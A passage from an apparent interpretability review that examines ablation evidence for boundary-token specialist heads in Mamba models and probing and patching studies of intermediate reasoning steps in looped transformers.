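In Mamba-1, silencing the start-of-text specialists raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than the control did in the 130-million-parameter model, and by 2.13 nats more in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. These differences correspond to factors of about 43 and 8 in probability. The specialists were identified using Wikipedia text, but silencing them had similar effects on the Pile, a more varied collection (3.76 and 1.64 nats).

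Jiang and Zhang conclude that the selected units in Mamba-1 are responsible for the effect. This is reasonable when those units are compared with random channels. But they did not report whether a set of channels selected differently would work equally well, and that test caused problems in Mamba-2.

### A different set of heads

The largest Mamba-2 model, with 2.7 billion parameters, has 254 specialists among its 5,120 heads. Jiang and Zhang selected a second set of 254 heads, ranking them by activation instead of applying the one-class rule. The two sets share only 13 heads, about as many as expected by chance. Silencing the second set did at least as much damage as silencing the first.

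The effect might have come entirely from the shared heads, so they also silenced those heads alone, and then the rest of each set without them. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, after subtracting the control:

| Model and target | Specialists | Second set | Shared heads | Specialists only | Second set only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | 1.02 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
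| 1.3B, newline | 1.76 | 8.24 | 1.21 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.26 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newline | 6.79 | 7.34 | 3.40 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Each row has at least one positive value in the last two columns, so the shared heads do not explain the whole effect. But the last row is the only one where both unshared groups do more damage than random heads. At the start of a text in the larger model, the second set's effect seems to come from the 13 heads it shares with the specialists. These results are good evidence that the specialists are not the only heads that matter, but much weaker evidence for two separate circuits. Jiang and Zhang also added this test after seeing the main results.

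The result also does not show that one set is a backup for the other. If either set were sufficient alone, silencing one should do little harm, as with the short-range number units in the agreement LSTM. When silencing either set does harm, both probably contribute something the model needs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that when a computation needs every step in a chain, corrupting activations identifies all of the components. Two sets of heads could each contain part of such a chain.

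Showing that two sets of units are each sufficient requires a different test, like the patching that found several sufficient sets in a parity network. Yavuz (2026) ran such a test on three small transformer language models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* Each question had two steps, such as naming the villain in the main character's film. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a question about the first step changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

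Jiang and Zhang did not test whether either set of heads is sufficient when the other heads are silenced. Until someone does, it is premature to ask which set is "the" circuit, because both may be incomplete.

### Similar responses, different effects

The second problem concerns the dual heads, which make up 27% of heads in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 35% in the larger one. Their average responses to start-of-text and newline tokens point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.90, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the specialists. This might suggest that the dual heads handle both kinds of boundary.

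In the larger model, silencing the specialists raised the loss on newlines in Wikipedia text by 7.42 nats more than the control did. Silencing the 1,810 dual heads lowered that loss by 0.87 nats, leaving it 5.79 nats below the loss after silencing random heads. Perhaps the damaged model predicts newlines more often, much as the damaged Italian LSTMs defaulted to singular verbs.

On the Pile the contrast was much smaller, with 1.57 nats for the specialists and 0.53 for the dual heads, both above the control. In the smaller model, the dual heads' unusually low damage on Wikipedia newlines disappeared when the researchers also excluded specialists from the random sets.

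The similarity is only weakly informative, because random heads matched for number and depth also had cosines of 0.82 to 0.86, and generalists reached 0.90 to 0.91. The measure also compares two responses of the same heads, so it doesn't show that dual heads respond like specialists. Some dual heads don't respond to the start-of-text token at all. The experiment does show that a strong response to boundaries is a poor guide to a head's effect on predictions.

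### Changing Δ or silencing the output

The most direct test of the selection rule is to change the quantity that it measures. Jiang and Zhang compared three interventions on the same specialists. The table gives the rise in loss at the start of a text and at newlines, without subtracting a control:

| Model | Δ input set to zero | Δ set to its median | Output silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 3.02 / 0.93 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 3.97 / 1.15 |
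| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 1.71 / 0.03 | 0.39 / 3.03 | 1.87 / 0.62 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | 0.10 / −0.08 | 0.09 / −0.03 | 1.49 / 3.74 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 1.73 / 7.32 |

In Mamba-2, changing Δ moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Silencing is expected to have a larger effect because it removes everything a head contributes at every token. The small effect of changing Δ matters more, because it suggests that the response that led the researchers to these heads plays almost no part in the predictions they measured.

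The contrast with Mamba-1 is less certain, because the first column covers two different interventions. In Mamba-1, the intervention sets Δ to zero, so the channel writes nothing to its state, which is close to silencing it. In Mamba-2, it removes only the input-dependent part of Δ and leaves a learned constant. The median intervention is probably a fairer comparison. At the start of a text, it had a modest effect in Mamba-1 too, although it raised the loss on newlines by 3.03 nats in the larger model.

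The test may also miss a role for Δ. At the first token of a text the state is still empty, so a large Δ has nothing to clear. A better test would join two unrelated documents and check whether changing Δ lets the first interfere with the second. However, the small effects at newlines, where the state is not empty, are evidence against Δ having an important role in resetting the state.

In other settings, Δ can matter a great deal. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 on random sequences that repeated once. Its loss was 5.81 nats lower on the second copy than the first. This advantage fell to 0.50 nats when they fixed Δ to one average value per channel in every layer, and to 2.70 nats when they kept a separate average for each position.

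### Finding a fact in a longer text

Jiang and Zhang also tested whether the specialists matter for retrieval. They hid a fact in a text of 1,024 tokens and asked the model for it, with ten trials at each of three depths. They counted a trial as a success if the average loss on the answer was below 3 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% per token.

The largest Mamba-1 and the largest Mamba-2 each succeeded in all 30 trials, but failed in all 30 when their start-of-text specialists were silenced. Silencing one random set of the same size caused no failures.

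A second control silenced other units with large Δ activations, matching the number of specialists in each layer. Retrieval still worked every time in Mamba-2 but failed every time in Mamba-1, so the specialists are not the only important set of units in Mamba-1 either. This weakens the claim that selecting units by response works in Mamba-1 but not in Mamba-2.

For Mamba-2, the retrieval test is the best evidence that the specialists do something distinctive. Silencing the dual heads, which are about seven times as numerous, still left a success rate of 40%. The study does not report retrieval for the second set of 254 heads or after changes to Δ alone, so it is unclear whether the specialists are unique in this task and whether their response to boundaries plays any role in it.

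### Damage from an unusual state

Silencing hundreds of heads at every token makes it more likely that some of the damage comes from putting the model in an unusual state rather than from losing what the heads computed. This share of the damage can be large. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replaced each component of a small GPT-2 with the constant that did the least harm. Any constant removes all the information the component carries about the current input, so extra damage from a different constant must have another cause. On a task like the one with repeated names, replacing the median component with its best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero.

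Yavuz found an extreme case in the language model Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other questions had almost no effect, because their activity hardly changed between questions. The model relied on these neurons being active, but they did not seem to carry information about the particular question.

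One of Jiang and Zhang's own results also looks like this kind of damage. When they set the side branch of Mamba-1's specialists to a fixed positive value instead of zero, the smallest model's loss rose by 26.6 nats more than the control. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of about 10.8 nats. The altered model must therefore have given high probability to wrong tokens, which missing information alone would not explain. They interpret the large effect as support for a mechanism that runs through Mamba's selective updates, but it seems at least as likely that the intervention put the model in an abnormal state.

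The random sets are a useful control, but they match only the number of heads, not the size of the disturbance. Silencing specialists with larger outputs would disturb the model more, whatever those outputs meant. Kousar and Zia show how to control for this in MambaVision, an image classifier that combines Mamba layers with attention. They compared replacing a block's output with its average to making a change of exactly the same size with the channels shuffled. For the block that seemed most important, replacement lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points and the shuffled change lowered it by 1.29, so the block's apparent importance came from its position in the network.

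For groups of blocks, the content mattered more. Replacing all six attention blocks in the smallest model caused a drop of 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes that kept the blocks' disturbances aligned. Jiang and Zhang also silenced large groups, so the effects they measured may well include a loss of content. The retrieval controls in Mamba-2 suggest the same. A shuffled control on the specialists' output would show how much of the damage comes from lost content.

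### Other measures and shared gates

Jiang and Zhang predicted that other measures of the sink would pick out mostly the same units. They tried four, based on unusually large inputs, how long the state lasts, how often Δ is large, and the fixed decay rates. For each, they compared the top 10% of units with the specialists and scored the overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. They expected at least three measures to score above 0.4, but the reported scores were 0.07 to 0.15, where chance gives about 0.05. So the choice of measure largely determines which units count as the sink, even before anyone intervenes on them.

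They suggest that Mamba-2's shared gates explain its results. If 64 channels must use the same Δ, a head may have to respond to several kinds of boundary, and many heads share the handling of each kind. To check whether large units alone produce this pattern, they grouped Mamba-1's channels at random. Even with 64 channels per group, about 29% of the groups were specialists and 28% were dual, compared with 5% and 35% in Mamba-2. Grouping channels after training is therefore not enough to reproduce the pattern.

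This is consistent with their explanation, but the two designs also differ in other ways, such as state size. The gates in Mamba-1 are not fully independent either, because each layer computes them all from a much smaller set of shared values. Testing the explanation would require training two models that differ only in whether their gates are shared.

The evidence so far comes from one preprint about one phenomenon, with units selected on 30 Wikipedia documents. Most of its main error estimates reflect the choice of random heads but not the choice of documents. Jiang and Zhang nevertheless recommend re-examining earlier work on models with shared gates, such as Sharma and colleagues' study of factual recall. But that study used Mamba-1, and it located facts by patching rather than by response strength.

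The warning applies to anyone who selects Mamba-2 heads by response alone. As a check, Jiang and Zhang propose selecting a second set of heads by a different rule and doing only two more ablation runs, one silencing the heads found only in the first set and the other silencing those found only in the second.

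## Transformers that repeat their layers: probing intermediate steps

A Mamba model updates its state once for every token it reads. A looped transformer, also called a depth-recurrent transformer, goes over the same tokens several times. It applies a block of ordinary transformer layers to all positions at once, then feeds the result back into the same block. With $h^{(t)}$ for the activations at all positions after $t$ loops, and $e$ for the encoded input, the update is

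$$h^{(t+1)} = B(h^{(t)}, e)$$

This is the general recurrent update from earlier, except that the input stays the same and $t$ counts loops instead of positions in the text. The Sokoban network combines both kinds of recurrence, since it runs its layers three times before each move. The state has to carry forward the progress of the computation, but it doesn't have to compress the text, because attention can read every earlier position in each loop.

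Many looped models also have a prelude, which is a set of layers that runs once before the loops, and a coda, which runs once after them. Some models add the encoded input at every loop, which is known as input injection, while others receive it only at the start.

Language models usually solve multi-step problems better if they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. A looped model can compute for longer without writing anything, but this leaves no written reasoning to read. If each loop carried out one step, researchers could recover the steps by decoding the state after each loop. For 2 × 3 + 1, the state would hold 6 after the first loop and 7 after the second.

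### Two decoders that disagree

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Huginn-3.5B, a language model with two prelude layers, four looped layers and two coda layers. They gave it sums with three single-digit numbers, told it to write only the answer, and ran 16 loops. They decoded the output of every layer in two ways. The logit lens, which other researchers had used on Mamba, applies the model's output layer directly to that output. The coda lens runs the two coda layers first, as the model does after its last loop.

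The results depended heavily on the layer and the decoder. After the fourth looped layer, the logit lens returned words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens returned digits from the same activations. After the first looped layer, the logit lens returned many digits and the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output has to suit both the coda and the start of the next loop.

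To look for intermediate results, the researchers chose the most readable layer for each decoder and tracked how highly the decoder ranked the intermediate and final results there. The model answered only 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly, and they used 67 of these correctly answered questions, in which the two results were different single digits. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result should have risen first. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final result generally ahead. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth loop, which might mean that the model was revising its answer.

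Lu and colleagues call this limited evidence of readable steps, and they don't rule out hidden ones. They used the token "the" as their comparison, which is a weak baseline because all digits should rise in rank once a model has encoded that the answer is a digit. A random digit would have been a better comparison. They also trained no probes, so they could have missed results stored in a form that the output layer cannot decode.

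Adding more loops didn't help much either. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, then levelled off. With written reasoning, it was at least 24.9%.

### Layers that settle

Extra loops can stop helping because the state stops changing. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 loops on GSM8K problems and measured how far each layer's output in each loop was from its output in the last loop. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to use loops. The outputs of the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

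When the state settles, the looped block has reached a fixed point, like those in the sentiment networks, but its layers still do different things. For example, if a block's first layer halves a number and its second layer adds 3, then starting from 0, the number after each full loop is 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6. The first layer's output approaches 3, so the state ends up alternating between 3 and 6, and each layer has its own fixed point. In the three models that settled, each model's state likewise follows the same closed path in every loop.

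Blayney and colleagues proved that attention patterns also stop changing as the state settles, because a layer's attention depends on its input. Consistent with this, they also found that each layer's attention in one loop closely resembled its attention in other loops, even in Ouro over the first eight loops. This helps explain the results from Huginn, because a decoder that works at one point on the path may fail at the next.

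Input injection seems to help the state settle. None of the untrained 12-layer designs settled without it. Blayney and colleagues also trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number sets how much of the old state carries over to the next loop. At 0.25, the model remained stable well beyond the 16 loops used in training. At 1, the state kept growing and the model's predictions worsened.

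Once the state has settled at a fixed point, further loops cannot add new steps, so any step-by-step reasoning has to happen earlier. In Huginn, probes for the answers to multiple-choice questions improved for about ten loops and then levelled off. But a model could reach its fixed point either by working in steps or by gradually improving a guess, and the fixed point doesn't show which.

### Answers that a probe can read early

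In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) asked whether a model's state contains information about an answer before the model can give it. The study trained a looped transformer with 30 million parameters on questions about an invented world of entities and relations. Each question names an entity and a chain of relations to follow from it, and there are 40 possible answers. Training began with short chains and moved on to longer ones when the model answered more than 95% of new questions correctly.

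Lam-Muir trained one model on questions written in symbols and another on English-like sentences. The symbolic model took 70 epochs to learn chains of three relations, while the English-like model took 13,055. The English-like model then learned chains of four in eight more epochs. Its accuracy on those had stayed close to zero until then, which raised the question of whether it had been learning something that its answers did not show.

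The probes were linear and predicted the final answer from the state just before the answer position, using only questions that the model had not yet answered correctly. The table shows their accuracy on held-out questions:

| | Symbols (%) | English-like (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Untrained model | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Guess based on answer frequency | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Uniform chance | 2.5 | 2.5 |

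As a further control, Lam-Muir shuffled the labels 1,000 times. For the symbolic model, no shuffled version scored above 6.4%, so the trained model's 10.2% is fairly convincing. The English-like result is much weaker. It beat the shuffled labels (p = 0.013), but those averaged only 2.9%, less than guessing from the frequencies would score. The probe beat the frequency guess by just 0.8 points, and its correct predictions covered only 16 of the 40 answers.

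Lam-Muir claims only that the information is accessible, because the study did not test whether changing the state would change the answer. The probe also predicts only the final answer, so even a high score would not show which intermediate steps the model takes.

The study also could not show whether accessibility grew during training. A question leaves the probe's dataset once the model answers it correctly, so later probes use a different set of questions. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set that remained unanswered over time and included at least two questions for each answer, but no such set existed even for two consecutive saved versions of the model. Lam-Muir rightly did not estimate a curve, since it would have mixed changes in the model with changes in the questions.

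*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026), an earlier paper on this line of models, reports that intermediate results never appeared when decoded through the output layer. This agrees with the Huginn study but has the same limitation, since the output layer may be unable to decode intermediate results even when they are present.

### Swapping states between loops

Several groups intervened between loops in 2026, mostly by patching. Nearly all used small models trained on artificial tasks with known intermediate results.

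In *Inside the Loop* (2026), Sesodia, Sock and colleagues trained transformers to follow arrows around a ring of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the arrows in random order, and the model has to name the node it reaches after a given number of steps. In a model with four layers and eight loops, linear probes could read the successive nodes in order, about one per loop. In an ordinary 32-layer transformer that solved the task, probes could read no node beyond the starting one until layer 26, and then could read all of them within a few layers.

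To test whether the looped model uses these states, the researchers replaced the state at the answer position with the one from another run on the same ring with a different starting node. On six-step walks, two of the three trained models always gave the other run's answer when the swap came after the second loop. The third model did so only when the swap came after the sixth loop.

This shows that the copied state determines the answer, but the state could contain the second run's starting node instead of the node it had reached. Copying a state from a different ring is a better test, because the model should then continue from the copied node along its own ring. Only one of five trained models did this, so the evidence that each loop moves forward from the current node is weaker than the probes suggest.

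Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, ran a more specific test. They used a model released with *Loop, Think, & Generalize* by Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), which answers questions about chains of facts. The prompt gives an entity and ten relations, and the model has to recall each link from its weights. Massoli and colleagues trained probes to read the intermediate entities, then replaced only the part of the state that lies along the probes' directions:

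$$\tilde h = h + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

Here $P$ keeps only the component along those directions. The donor run had a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. After the swap, the model gave the answer implied by the donor's entity in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the loop. From the second loop on, this was 68 to 82 percentage points more than with random directions. At the first loop, swapping along random directions produced the donor's answer 51% of the time.

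When the donors had reached the same entity through different relations, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, so the patched component seems to carry the entity and very little about how the model reached it. This strongly supports the probing results, though the evidence comes from one trained model and from cases where the probes were already confident.

The Huginn study may have found so little partly because of its decoders. Sesodia and colleagues point out that the logit lens recovered every step in only one trained model for each number of loops, while linear probes recovered the steps in most of the models. Huginn was also trained differently, with a randomly varying number of loops and data that had no known intermediate results. Nobody seems to have patched Huginn in this way, so whether it has hidden steps remains open.

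### Readable but no longer usable

A looped model can keep an intermediate result after it stops being useful. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found this in a small model that also follows chains of relations. Each new entity appears at the position of the relation that leads to it, and the model uses it at the next position to compute the next entity. They copied the state for one entity to a later position and measured how strongly the model predicted the entity that should come next.

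The score was 0.650 with a newly computed state. It fell to 0.038 with a state for the same entity that had been through more loops, although the logit lens still identified the entity 96.9% of the time. Adding a single direction to the older state raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from a new state lowered the score to 0.031. Unlike most examples of unused information, this one includes a change that makes the information usable again.

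*DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a similar problem in two-step questions. The intermediate entity was often decodable after the first loop, but in a form the second loop could not use well. Adding the entity's ordinary token embedding nearly closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Models can also reach correct answers without readable intermediate results. In one task that Liang and colleagues studied, each step multiplies a running number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, such as 50. If the next input is 5, running numbers of 3 and 13 both lead to 16, so the model doesn't need to distinguish them. On tasks like this, models solved longer problems than they had seen in training even when the early running numbers were hard to decode. A probe's failure to recover the exact number therefore wouldn't show that the model was guessing.

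### How much one loop does

Looking for one intermediate result per loop assumes that the model works at a fixed pace. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that training largely sets this pace. If a model has to process 12 positions in four loops during training, it learns to solve about three per loop. Massoli and colleagues found that training also affects when single recalled facts become readable. Facts became readable gradually in models trained only on the last loop's output, but were readable after the first loop in models trained on every loop's output with a separate readout for each.

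Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, changed how far a trained model advances in one loop without changing its layers. The model had learned to follow eight arrows through a graph in six loops. They trained two linear maps to alter its state before one extra loop, one to make it advance by one node and the other by two. On new graphs, the maps succeeded 99.6% and 98.2% of the time, respectively. Each map acts on one token at a time and cannot look up an arrow elsewhere in the prompt, so the unchanged layers must do the lookup.

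Attention accounts for some of this effect. Across three such models, copying only the attention patterns from altered runs into ordinary ones raised one-step accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. Wu and colleagues also tested a lightly retrained version of Ouro with 2.6 billion parameters, on questions about who holds a letter after it has changed hands eight times. Copying the attention patterns raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 248 out of 256. However, they had trained the maps to produce these changes, so the experiments are better evidence of what the shared layers can do with a suitable state than of what they normally do.
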